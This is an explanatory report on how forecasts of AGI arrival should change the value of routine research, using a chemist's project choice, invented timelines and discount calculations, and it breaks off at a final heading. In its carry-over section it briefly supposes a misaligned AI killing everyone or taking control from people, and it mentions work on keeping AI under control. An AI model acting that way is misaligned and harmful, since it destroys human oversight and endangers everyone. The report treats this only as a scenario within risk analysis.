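# How expected AGI dates should change the value of routine research

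## The decision and the forecasts behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system about as capable as skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. People who study AGI disagree by decades about when it will exist, but some expect it within a few years. A researcher who takes that forecast seriously faces an awkward decision about this year's work. Suppose a battery chemist has planned twelve months of experiments, each varying one ingredient in an electrolyte her group has studied for a decade. The work is sound and her funder expects it. Should she run the experiments, choose another project, or spend the year training students?

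She plans to spend the year on routine research, which is incremental work within an established programme, such as the next experiment, replication, dataset, proof or paper. Doing it herself is direct work. Field-building means recruiting, training, mentoring or organising other people to do the research. Both have a payoff lag, the time between starting the work and its having most of its effect. The lag is easy to underestimate because it continues after the work is finished. The electrolyte study takes twelve months at the bench, but it has most of its effect only when another laboratory or a manufacturer uses the result, perhaps four years after she starts. A student who joins her this autumn may need about as long before producing much independent work.

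The arrival date of AGI can change the value of the experiments in three ways. First, AI may transform the industry before anyone can use the result. Second, AI may produce the same result anyway, so that a year of her work only makes it available sooner. Third, effort may matter more in some futures than in others. A method for keeping AI systems under control could be very valuable if dangerous systems are two years away and few people are working on the problem, but much less so if thousands of people have twenty years to find it. This third effect matters mainly to people who want to influence how AI turns out, while the first two also apply to the chemist, a historian or a number theorist.

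To weigh any of this, she needs a timeline, meaning her own probability distribution over the date of arrival. Arrival is the moment when AI reaches a stated threshold.

### Timelines to what?

Two forecasters can give AGI dates ten years apart without disagreeing, if one means the automation of programming and the other means a transformed economy. So the threshold has to be defined before the date can be interpreted.

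Automated AI research is the earliest threshold in most discussions. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, divides it into steps. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI that programs so well that the leading AI company, if it had to choose, would give up its human software engineers before it gave up AI coding. The next step is a Superhuman AI Researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. Both definitions concern work inside AI companies, so a system could meet either one and still be unable to help with research on electrolytes.

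AGI is broader, since it covers nearly all cognitive work. The nearest equivalent in the AI Futures Project's forecasts is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), an AI that at least matches the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Since AGI only has to match skilled people, a forecaster's date for TED-AI should be no earlier than their date for AGI.

Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the world on a civilisational scale. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, uses this threshold in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay from early 2026. He loosely defines it as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its makers never intended. He chose this threshold because people mostly want their plans to produce results before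 that point, and plans that mature afterwards will probably face serious disruption.

None of these thresholds is sharp. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers planning their route from the valley can sensibly talk about being inside the cloud and prepare for poor visibility, but once they reach the first thin mist they can't agree whether they have entered it. Ord thinks we have reached that stage with AGI. In February 2026 *Nature* ran a piece arguing that current frontier systems already count as AGI, and though Ord sets the bar somewhat higher, he accepts that the question is open. It is therefore more useful for the chemist to choose a threshold by its consequences for her work than by whether it counts as AGI.

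People disagree about how much time separates the thresholds. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects the gap to be short, because a company with a Superhuman AI Researcher can use it to build better AI and so reach TED-AI quickly. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes the claim that AI will soon fully automate AI research from the claim that progress will then accelerate until it yields superintelligence. He thinks recent evidence supports the first strongly and the second only moderately. Ord is more doubtful. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, he compared a new superintelligent system to a brilliant recent graduate, who could get an entry-level job anywhere but would still lack what people learn in thirty years of practice. Gaining that experience might take anywhere from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Someone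 could therefore consistently believe that AI research will be automated by 2027 and that laboratories will still need experienced chemists in 2032.

The choice of threshold follows from the decision. A machine-learning researcher who wonders whether an AI company's systems will soon run her experiments should forecast automated AI research. The chemist, asking the same thing, should forecast AGI and then add time for AI to gain access to laboratories and experience of working in them. If her worry is instead that nobody will want a better electrolyte by the time she has one, she should forecast transformative AI. People working on AI safety may need a date earlier than any visible transformation. The list of possible milestones from thezvi includes a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change how things play out, and work meant to inform those decisions has to land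 before it. (They may also want to weight each date by how much the decisions made around it matter.)

### Why a median year misleads

Once people have settled on a threshold for AGI, they usually ask what year it will be reached. The answer is normally a median, the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not, and it is a poor basis for planning.

Ord's main example is the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027* and probably the best-known advocate of short timelines. Ord reports in his essay for Forethought that, in early 2026, Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely single year for AI to reach the level of top human experts. But he gave only a 27% chance of this happening by then, because his distribution has a long tail of later dates. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest 10% of the probability, ran from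 2027 to some time after 2050.

A median date is not enough to plan with, because plans also depend on how the probability is spread around it. Kokotajlo's median is 2030, but his forecast puts close to half the probability after 2030 and gives a better than one-in-four chance that AGI arrives before the end of 2028. A planner who looked only at the median might wrongly drop a project that pays off in 2032 as pointless, or wrongly treat one that pays off at the end of 2028 as safe. Someone certain that AGI would arrive in 2030 would have the same median as Kokotajlo but ought to make quite different plans.

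Ord divides the forecast by American presidential term to make the point to policymakers. It implies a 28% chance that AGI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% in all later terms together. The next term has the largest share, but planning only for that term would ignore nearly two thirds of the probability. Such a plan would include no hedge against an early arrival and make no use of the extra time if AGI arrives late.

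Ord's own distribution, for transformative AI, has a similar shape but is wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He still gave 2038 when Wiblin interviewed him in July, adding that he couldn't rule out arrival within nine months. The lower end of his interval overlaps heavily with the forecasts of people who sound far more alarmed, so "long timelines" doesn't fully describe his view.

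Giving a single year can also mislead other people. Ord observes that most listeners take it as the date after which they may complain that the event has not happened. Much of the press reported *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction, although by the time of writing its authors treated 2027 as an illustrative early case. Some people who seem to disagree about timelines also hold compatible views. One person says that AI could transform the world within a few years, another says that ten to twenty years is more likely, and both statements are true on Ord's distribution.

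### The case for broad timelines

Ord thinks almost everyone *ought* to be very uncertain, because experts persistently disagree. This is a stronger claim than that people should report their uncertainty.

Well-informed people give very different dates for AGI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in early 2025 that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" was possible by 2026 or 2027 and almost certain by 2030. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize and formerly of the research organisation Epoch AI, had a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord argues in his essay for Forethought that anyone with a narrow distribution around either view must think it very unlikely that an equally capable peer sees the matter more clearly, when by symmetry that should happen about half the time. The disagreeing experts also come from different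 fields, with different evidence and rules of thumb, and no one person is well placed to judge all of it.

Ord also argues that the experts' own distributions are already broad. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each forecast when AI could replace 99% of the remote jobs that then existed. Their medians were far apart, but their curves overlapped considerably, and Ord suggests that mixing the three would be a reasonable approach. Every 80% interval in Epoch AI's summary of leading estimates from the same year spans at least 50 years. When Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers about when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined 80% intervals stretched from years to centuries.

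Disagreement among experts is a good argument against confident narrow forecasts, but it helps less in deciding where to centre a broad one. Treating experts as peers means giving them equal weight, and a reader may have grounds not to, because some experts have better track records and some forecasts are old. Several of the distributions Ord cites date from 2023, and part of their width reflects ignorance that three years of evidence has since reduced. Giving them full weight would mistake outdated information for current disagreement. A reader can accept Ord's advice about breadth and still put the centre well before or well after 2038.

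Wide uncertainty about when AGI will arrive also doesn't justify carrying on as before. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but changes nothing because experts also find it credible that it won't. A researcher who picks whichever AGI date suits her current project is making the same mistake. It isn't sensible for her to wait for the uncertainty to clear either, because Ord thinks it will probably last until AGI is imminent or already here.

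### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The forecasts with the nearest dates come from the AI Futures Project, and their simple arithmetic shows why they can shift so much. One of its methods starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The simple model assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. In August 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median guesses were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20x when an Automated Coder exists. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

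The forecast date depends heavily on the estimate of present uplift. If that estimate is 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, the same calculation needs almost nine doublings and ends in spring 2030. The full model is more complex and includes a doubling time that shrinks as automation spreads. The project also tried anchoring the model on company revenue and on the length of task that AI can complete, and all three methods gave similar dates. The group found this somewhat encouraging but conceded in a brief caveat that its members might have unintentionally chosen inputs that confirmed what they already believed.

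New evidence came in November 2026, when METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the dangers of AI systems, published its findings from an 11-week examination of Anthropic's internal records. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, at least on easily measured tasks, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the making of better AI.) METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, including most of the evidence that METR found convincing, so outsiders have to take much of it on trust.

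Lifland and colleagues shortened their forecasts within days, and warned that in their hurry they might have made modelling errors, though probably none that would overturn the conclusions. thezvi, who read the same report more cautiously, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility.

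Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, rejects this whole picture. He looks at how staff at OpenAI and Google actually use AI and finds the work messier and the tasks much shorter than benchmarks suggest. He also reports that from June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the short-timeline forecasts require. METR's evidence comes from inside Anthropic, while Naam uses little Anthropic data because, he says, the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Neither side's data can settle the disagreement until someone measures the same thing at both companies.

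Two broader sources give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts, along with superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records. It uses a demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, runs one question on "weakly general AI" and a harder one on the "first general AI system". The criteria for the harder question include passing a long adversarial Turing test and assembling a complicated model car.

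| Forecast | Threshold | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028, depending on the forecaster |
| Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Progress as fast as technically feasible | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
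| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | None | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026 | AGI, as the Institute defines it | AGI arrives before 2100 | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

Halstead's row predates the METR report, and he has since signed the November update. The row is still useful for its tail. His model gave 70% and nearly 90%, but he lowered both numbers because he thought they were too confident. The Metaculus and Institute figures also predate the METR report, so we can't infer from them how those forecasters would respond to it. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's August post gave a slightly more recent Metaculus figure, an AGI median of February 2033 as of 4 September.

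The conditions in the table matter as much as the years. The Institute's panel gave a median 80% chance that most panellists will agree AGI exists before 2100, and the 2050 date applies only if it does. Multiplying through gives something like a 40% chance by 2050, so without the condition the experts' median would fall later still. (This is rough, since the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.) Lifland and colleagues' condition works the other way. They forecast a world in which nobody deliberately slows AI down, and a reader who thinks governments or companies might do so has to adjust:

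P(arrival by a date) = P(slowdown) × P(arrival by that date, given a slowdown) + P(no slowdown) × P(arrival by that date, given none)

If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by some date when nobody slows down and a 10% chance when somebody does, the overall chance depends on how likely a slowdown is. With a 30% chance of a slowdown, it is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 50%, or 38%.

Differing definitions account for only some of the gap between 2027 and 2050. TED-AI appears at least as demanding as the Institute's definition of AGI, yet Lifland and colleagues still give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In another 2026 report, on the future of AI research, the Institute said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to shift the panel's dates earlier, but not to drop the panel.

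### Three distributions to calculate with

This report compares projects using the three timelines below throughout. Each gives the chance that AGI arrives within a given number of years from today. The timelines are invented for the calculations and don't represent any forecaster's view. Their names describe only their shape.

| | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years | Later than 10 years, or never |
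|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short view | 10% | 40% | 55% | 75% | 25% |
| Broad view | 3% | 10% | 20% | 43% | 57% |
| Slow view | 1% | 3% | 7% | 20% | 80% |

The figures are cumulative, so the 40% in the short view includes the 10% from the first year. Subtracting an earlier figure from a later one gives the chance that AGI arrives between those dates. Between the end of the first year and the end of the third, that chance is 30% on the short view and 7% on the broad view. Linear interpolation is accurate enough for dates between columns, and gives 6.5% for the broad view after two years. The last column deserves more attention than it usually gets, because even the short view leaves a one in four chance that the chemist will still not have AGI in ten years.

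A researcher can write down their own timeline in perhaps half an hour. They start with the decision and name the threshold that bears on it, specifically enough that a colleague could later say whether AI had reached it. They then fill in the four columns and put the remaining probability in the fifth. Next they check the gaps between columns, because each gap is also a forecast. People who are happy with "55% within five years" sometimes have doubts when they notice how much of that probability they have assigned to a single year. Finally, they state whether the numbers assume that nobody slows AI development down.

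Anyone who finds several forecasters credible can take a weighted average of their forecasts. A chemist who gives 30% weight to the short view, 50% to the broad view and 20% to the slow view gets a three-year probability of 0.3 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 3, or about 18%. The same calculation gives about 5% for one year, 28% for five and 48% for ten. The weights are a judgement, and she should expect to be unsure of them.

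She should also put the date at the top of the page, because a timeline copied from last year's notes may no longer match anyone's view, including its author's. For example, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

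## What a possible early arrival does to the value of a project

The chemist can now use her written timeline to quantify her first worry, that AGI will arrive before anybody has used her result. She also needs the payoff lag, which is about four years for the electrolyte study, and the carry-over value, which is the share of a result's value that survives if AGI arrives before that lag is over.

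### The basic sum

Call the payoff lag L, the chance that AGI arrives within it F(L), and the carry-over value c. With probability 1 − F(L), AGI is still to come when the work pays off, and the work is worth everything she expected. With probability F(L), AGI has already arrived and the work is worth only the fraction c. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives:

Share of value kept = (1 − F(L)) + c × F(L)

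By interpolation, the broad view gives a 15% chance of arrival within four years. If arrival would make the electrolyte study worthless, c is 0 and the study keeps 85% of its value. If half its value would survive, it keeps 85% plus half of 15%, or 92.5%. On the short view, the study would keep about 53% in the first case and 76% in the second. These are shares of the value she would put on the study if AGI were impossible, so that value should already allow for ordinary risks such as failed experiments.

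Ord applies this calculation to his own writing, setting c to 0. After publishing *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, he thought there wasn't enough time to write another before AI reached the critical moment. He now believes he gave that argument too much weight. In his essay for Forethought, he estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, including planning, getting a book deal, writing, the publisher's schedule and at least a year for readers to take it up. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value he would otherwise have calculated. He may end up regretting the effort, but losing a fifth of the value is seldom enough to rule out a good project.

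The result depends on his timeline. His five-year figure matches the broad view, and someone with the short view would keep only 45% of the same book.

### A one-year paper against a five-year project

To choose between projects, a researcher has to compare their discounts. Suppose the chemist can either write a paper that has its whole effect a year from now, perhaps by settling a measurement dispute that is holding up another group, or start a project whose benefit comes in five years. The table shows how much of its value each keeps if c is 0. It also shows how many times as valuable as the paper the project must be, before any allowance for AGI, to be the better choice.

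| | Short view | Broad view | Slow view |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year paper keeps | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Five-year project keeps | 45% | 80% | 93% |
| Lead the project needs, c = 0 | 2.0 times | 1.2 times | 1.06 times |
| Lead the project needs, c = 0.5 for both | 1.3 times | 1.1 times | 1.03 times |

The required lead is the paper's share divided by the project's. On the short view that is 90/45, so the project has to be worth twice as much as the paper. If half of each result's value would survive arrival, the paper keeps 95% and the project 72.5%, and the required lead falls to about 1.3. The surviving fraction may differ between the two, though. If the project would keep 80% of its value after arrival and the paper nothing, their shares on the short view are almost equal, at 89% for the project and 90% for the paper.

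A discount that applies equally to every option leaves their ranking unchanged. The electrolyte study and training a new student each take about four years to pay off. If their carry-over values are also similar, both lose about the same share of their value on any timeline, so this calculation can't help the chemist choose between them. If a colleague persuaded her to switch from the slow view to the short one, she would value both options less but learn nothing about which is better. Timelines matter most to someone whose options pay off at very different times.

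Routine work with a short lag therefore loses the least value. A replication that other laboratories are waiting for, or a repair to shared software, might be useful within months. Ord's list of work that takes years to yield benefits consists mostly of ambitious projects, such as founding a research field, building an organisation or doing foundational research. So the risk of arriving too late, taken alone, favours small papers over ambitious programmes. AI may soon be able to write small papers itself, but that is a separate reason to doubt their value. Some routine work, such as the electrolyte study, also has a long lag.

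A shared discount can also change a decision when one of the options isn't research. Suppose a doctor splits her week between a clinic, where patients benefit at once, and a laboratory, whose results help patients five years later. On the short view, her laboratory days lose 55% of their value and her clinic days almost none. Cook models this choice for people who give money to global health and animal welfare in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions*. He divides their options into fast ones, such as pain relief, whose benefit ends when the spending does, and slow ones, such as schooling or animal welfare laws, which keep producing benefits for years.

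In Cook's main example, the best fast option does five times as much good as the best slow one in its first year, but only a quarter as much over the long run if AGI never interrupts. The best plan in his model includes some spending on both, because each has diminishing returns. When he moves the median AGI date from 2040 to 2030 and changes nothing else, the recommended spending on fast options rises. Cook built the model for illustration, warns that it is sensitive to its inputs, and only weakly endorses its results. But the direction of the change doesn't depend on his particular numbers, because it follows from the basic calculation.

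### Results that people use for years

Most results deliver their value over time, although the comparison so far has treated each one as delivering all of it on a single date. Other chemists might start using a paper a year from now and keep using it for a decade, and AGI could arrive at any point during that decade.

Suppose people use the paper at a steady rate from the end of year 1 to the end of year 10, and it stops being useful when AGI arrives. Use at time t then counts only if AGI hasn't arrived by t, so the share of value kept is the average of 1 − F(t) over those nine years. On the broad view, the chance that AGI has already arrived averages 6.5% over the first two years of use, 15% over the next two and 31.5% over the last five. Weighted by the length of each period, the average is about 22%, so the paper keeps about 78% of its value. The same method gives about 48% on the short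 view and 91% on the slow view.

These figures are much lower than the 90, 97 and 99% that the paper kept when its value was treated as a single payoff, because arrival cuts off later use. They are close to the figures for the five-year project. A quick approximation is to use the average time until use as the payoff lag. Here that is 5.5 years, for which the basic calculation gives 43, 78 and 92%.

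The slower project's disadvantage shrinks if results last for years. Suppose people would use the project's result for nine years, as they would the paper's, from the end of year 5 to the end of year 14. The short view stops at year 10, but even if the chance of arrival stayed at 75% from then on, the project would keep only about 31% of its value. The paper keeps 48%, so the project needs a lead of about 1.6 times, down from 2.0. The paper's head start matters less because both results now depend heavily on years in which AGI may already exist.

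Economists who study the long-run benefits of research make a similar calculation using a yearly probability. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) assumes a 2% chance each year that the world will change so much that past trends no longer help predict a policy's effects. AGI accounts for 1.6 of those percentage points, and the rest covers extinction from other causes and major economic breaks. Clancy based the AGI figure on a panel at Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where he worked, whose members put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between 10% and 45%.

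In Clancy's model, the chance that the world is still recognisable after t years is then 0.98^t, which corresponds to 1 − F(L) here. He also assumes that once the world has changed, people's welfare won't depend on whether science had previously gone faster, which is equivalent to setting c to 0.

At 2% a year, a benefit ten years away keeps 82% of its value, close to the slow view's 80%. Clancy's preferred estimate is that the average dollar spent on science still does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to somebody who earns $50,000 a year. A shorter timeline would lower that estimate. The broad view's 43% chance of AGI within ten years works out at about 5.5% a year. Ignoring growth in population and income, a benefit that starts in 20 years and then lasts indefinitely is worth roughly a sixth as much at 5.5% as at 2%. If Clancy's estimate is right, a dollar spent on research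 as a whole would still do much more good than his benchmark dollar, even after a sixfold cut.

People often convert a median arrival date into a yearly rate, which is convenient to use. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about transformative AI (TAI), applies this to the method of GiveWell, which recommends charities. At the time, GiveWell discounted future benefits by 4% a year. Of that, 1.4 points allowed for benefits that might never materialise, and the other 2.6 were unrelated to upheavals like TAI. The post starts from an old median forecast of 2040, then 18 years away, and solves (1 − x)^18 = 0.5 to get a constant yearly chance of 3.8% that TAI arrives. According to the post, raising the total discount from 4% to 7% would cut the estimated cost-effectiveness of deworming charities by about 45%. Much of the estimated benefit of deworming children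 comes from their higher earnings as adults, in the later years that an early arrival would remove.

The post acknowledges that a constant rate is crude, and that a proper model would track the chance that no major change has happened by each year, which a timeline already gives. Over a decade, the constant rate introduces little error. The short view's 75% chance within ten years is equivalent to about 13% a year. At that rate a five-year project keeps 50% of its value, compared with 45% when she uses the timeline directly.

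The error grows over longer periods for anyone unsure which rate is right. A reader commenting on *The discount rate is not zero* cites a result by the climate economist Martin Weitzman, that over long periods the average discount depends mostly on the lowest plausible rate. Suppose a forest ecologist thinks the yearly chance of AGI is equally likely to be 10% or 1%, and her experiment pays off in 30 years. The chance that AGI has not arrived by then is about 4% at the higher rate and 74% at the lower. She should average these two chances, which means the experiment keeps 39% of its value on average. If she averaged the yearly rates first, she would use 5.5% and get only 18%. Economists have argued about whether Weitzman's averaging is right for interest rates, but it is right for chances of arrival because that is how probabilities combine.

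### What survives arrival

Most of the calculations above set c to 0, the most pessimistic assumption for ordinary research. The right value depends on what the world is like after AGI arrives and what kind of result the researcher has produced.

In a catastrophe, c is about 0. If a misaligned AI kills everyone or takes control away from people, nobody will benefit from the electrolyte paper. The formula discounts only the value yet to come, because any good the paper did before arrival still happened. Cook notes that slow charitable projects might also stop mattering for a happier reason, which is that everybody lives without scarcity. People who already have all the energy they want would gain little from a cheaper battery.

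Carry-over value is especially low for work meant to affect how AI turns out, because that work has to be finished before AGI arrives. A method for aligning the first very powerful systems is almost useless if it appears a year after them, whether or not they have caused a catastrophe. Some AI research is an exception, such as work on institutions for a society in which people have few jobs, because much of its use would come after AGI arrives.

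If AI rapidly replaces human research, people survive and may prosper, but within months AI systems do nearly all new research, and do it better. The chemist's recipe for an electrolyte might then be useful for only weeks before a better one replaces it, so c might be 0.1. A careful record of how a hundred batteries aged between 2026 and 2030 could keep far more of its value, because no AI system can go back and take the measurements. The same is true of historians' records of very old people's memories. So c can vary from almost 0 to almost 1, even within one laboratory.

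It can also exceed 1. A reader commenting on *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* points out that saving a life today might be worth more if AI later makes lives longer or better, while extra income might be worth less if AI makes the recipient rich anyway. A research result could also gain value. For example, a large, clean dataset that human scientists could only partly analyse might become more useful when AI systems can analyse all of it.

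The third case is slow diffusion, in which AGI exists but laboratories and industries work much as before for some time. Ord compares such a system to a brilliant recent graduate. He told Wiblin that there could be one delay while a superintelligent system gets into companies, and another while it learns enough about each role to perform at a senior level. His guess of six months to 20 years, which he prefaced with "I don't know", covers only the second delay and refers mostly to jobs like running a large company. The written summary of the interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), lists several things that could shorten the delay, including simulations and experience pooled across many copies of a system. But some of the relevant knowledge comes from events that happen about once a decade, and running more copies doesn't provide experience of an event that hasn't happened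 yet.

A diffusion lag is easier to model as a shift in dates than as a value of c. If research and industry carry on unchanged for d years after AGI arrives, the project loses its value only if AGI arrives more than d years before the payoff, so the expected share of its value that it keeps is 1 − F(L − d). The table applies this to the five-year project, assuming that the project keeps no value once diffusion is complete.

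| Diffusion lag | Short view | Broad view | Slow view |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 80% | 93% |
| 6 months | 49% | 82% | 94% |
| 2 years | 60% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 years or more | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two ends of Ord's range therefore lead to very different results. A lag of six months hardly helps the project, while any lag of five years or more removes the discount altogether. For a chemist who holds the short view, a good estimate of how fast AI will spread through battery research is worth as much as a better date for AGI. But if she already added time for AI to reach laboratories when she chose her threshold, she can't add it again here, because that would count the lag twice.

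People also disagree about whether slow diffusion could last. In the LessWrong comments on Ord's essay for Forethought, one reader finds it plausible that AI could do most economically valuable work with little supervision, yet fall short of people in some respects for at least a few years. Another replies that AI able to put half of humanity permanently out of work and double the pace of technology would also be extremely good at AI research. Conceptual progress on AI might then be a hundred times faster, they argue, and vastly superhuman systems would soon follow. The first reader became less certain after this reply. Nobody has observed either process, and the disagreement is about whether AI can do most jobs while it still lacks something that research requires. Somebody who finds the reply convincing should consider rapid replacement more likely than not.

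Since the chemist doesn't know which case she will face, her c is an average. Suppose she thinks that, if AGI arrives before her five-year project pays off, there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, a 40% chance of rapid replacement and a 40% chance of slow diffusion. She expects the project to keep none of its value in a catastrophe, 20% under rapid replacement and 90% under slow diffusion. Then c is 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.44. The project keeps about 69% of its value on the short view, 89% on the broad view and 96% on the slow view. All six inputs are invented, and she would struggle to defend any of them to within 10 points. But using them is better than automatically setting c to 0, which assumes that every AGI future makes her work worthless.

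### How often the best slow option stays best

As a rule of thumb, Ord guesses in his essay for Forethought that if a person's best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time once they allow for AI timelines. He gives no data, but reasons that the best option is quite often several times better than the second best, so it can remain the best even after a large discount.

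We can test this with the basic sum if we assume how large such leads usually are. Suppose the best option is at least r times as good as the runner-up with probability 1/r, so that it is at least twice as good half the time and at least three times as good a third of the time. That seems a fair reading of Ord's remark. Suppose also that the runner-up pays off in a year and that neither option keeps any value after arrival. The chance that the slow option stays best is then 1 divided by the lead it needs.

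| | Short view | Broad view | Slow view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead needed, five-year option | 2.0 times | 1.2 times | 1.06 times |
| Chance that it stays best | 50% | 82% | 94% |
| Lead needed, ten-year option | 3.6 times | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |
| Chance that it stays best | 28% | 59% | 81% |

Ord's own timeline is close to the broad view, on which the slow option stays best between 59% and 82% of the time, so his "half" looks too pessimistic. It looks more plausible if big leads are rarer than he suggests. Suppose the chance of a lead of at least r is 1/r², so that half of all best options lead by a factor of less than 1.4. On the broad view, a five-year option then stays best 68% of the time and a ten-year option 35%, so an option taking somewhere between five and ten years would stay best half the time. Ord may also have been allowing for the current neglectedness of AI safety, which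 he says can matter more than the risk of finishing late. That would count against slow options in AI safety but not in battery chemistry.

Several of the test's assumptions make the slow option look worse than it may be. The runner-up may also take years to pay off, some of the value may remain after AGI arrives, and people may use both results for a long time. Each of these would reduce the lead that the slow option needs. On the broad or slow view, a researcher in an ordinary discipline whose best project takes five years should therefore usually keep it. On the short view, the choice is closer to even, and a ten-year project needs either an exceptional lead or a result that will still be useful after AGI.

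Her estimate of the lead is the weak point, because when a researcher picks the highest of several uncertain estimates, she tends to pick a project she has overrated. Favourite long-term projects are easy to overrate because nobody will check them for years. An apparent lead of 1.3 could easily be an error. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* avoids this problem by using much larger leads. It says that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value to early AI, but that having 10 or 100 times the impact would easily outweigh this loss. That is true, but a chemist choosing between two studies in the same laboratory will rarely find one ten times better than the other.

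Refining the timeline is unlikely to settle a close case either. If the chemist raised the broad view's five-year chance of arrival from 20% to 25%, the lead her project needs would rise only from about 1.2 to 1.3. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule on AI risk interventions?* reports similarly that small changes in a funder's credence in short or medium timelines had relatively little effect on the best spending schedule, especially when the funder began by giving the two about equal weight. A funder who had been nearly certain of short timelines gained more from moving to medium ones, about 20% in the model's measure of value. The chemist would usually do better to spend a week asking potential users how much they want each result and how soon they could use it.

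## Whether to do research that AI may soon do faster

The chemist's second worry is that AI will produce her result anyway, so her work only makes it available sooner. If so, the value of her work depends on how much sooner the result arrives and what people do with it in the meantime.

### Counting the months gained

Suppose a project would take a researcher 24 months by hand, and a future AI system could do all of it in 2. If the system arrives 36 months from now and somebody gives it the problem at once, it finishes in month 38. She would finish in month 24, so starting now produces the result 14 months sooner. If the system arrives in 18 months, it finishes in month 20, four months before she would, and she could have spent her time on something else.

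The same sum works for any project:

Months gained = months until the AI arrives + months the AI needs − months the work takes by hand

A negative answer means that waiting finishes first, but this assumes she keeps working by hand once the AI exists, which she doesn't have to do. After 18 months she will have done three quarters of the project, and if the AI can do the rest at twelve times her speed, it will finish in another half a month. She would then have the result after 18.5 months, a month and a half sooner than if she had waited, which is a small gain for 18 months of work.

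The calculation also assumes that someone will ask an AI the question as soon as it can answer. People may not think to ask about an obscure point of medieval land law until years later, and each month of that delay adds to what a historian gains by doing the work now. Competition from other researchers reduces the gain. If another laboratory would publish the chemist's result in month 30, she gains at most 6 months, however slowly AI develops.

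Since she doesn't know when the AI will arrive, she has to average her gain over the possible dates in her timeline. The table shows this average for the 24-month project, assuming that the AI arrives with AGI, that somebody asks it for the result at once, and that she can't hand over unfinished work. Her gain is the number of months, up to the end of year 10, in which people have the result only because she did the work. It can be at most 96 months.

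| | Short view | Broad view | Slow view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that waiting finishes first | 22.5% | 6% | 2% |
| Average months gained, out of 96 | 43 | 73 | 87 |

Even on the short view, she gains about three and a half years on average. More than half of that average comes from the one-in-four chance that AGI takes longer than ten years. These figures overlap with the discount for early arrival, so if she has already set a low carry-over value because AI would soon supply the same result, she shouldn't subtract the months after arrival again.

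The value of getting a result a month sooner varies widely. Fourteen extra months of slightly better batteries is a modest benefit, and so is letting another laboratory start its next study 14 months sooner, if AI will soon do that study too. But a patient who dies in month 30 can't use a treatment discovered in month 38. Other results have a deadline, such as a survey of fish stocks, which may lose most of its value once the government has set its quotas. Work on AI safety often has a deadline too, so gaining 14 months matters a lot if it lets a method meet that deadline, but hardly at all otherwise.

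### When waiting finishes sooner

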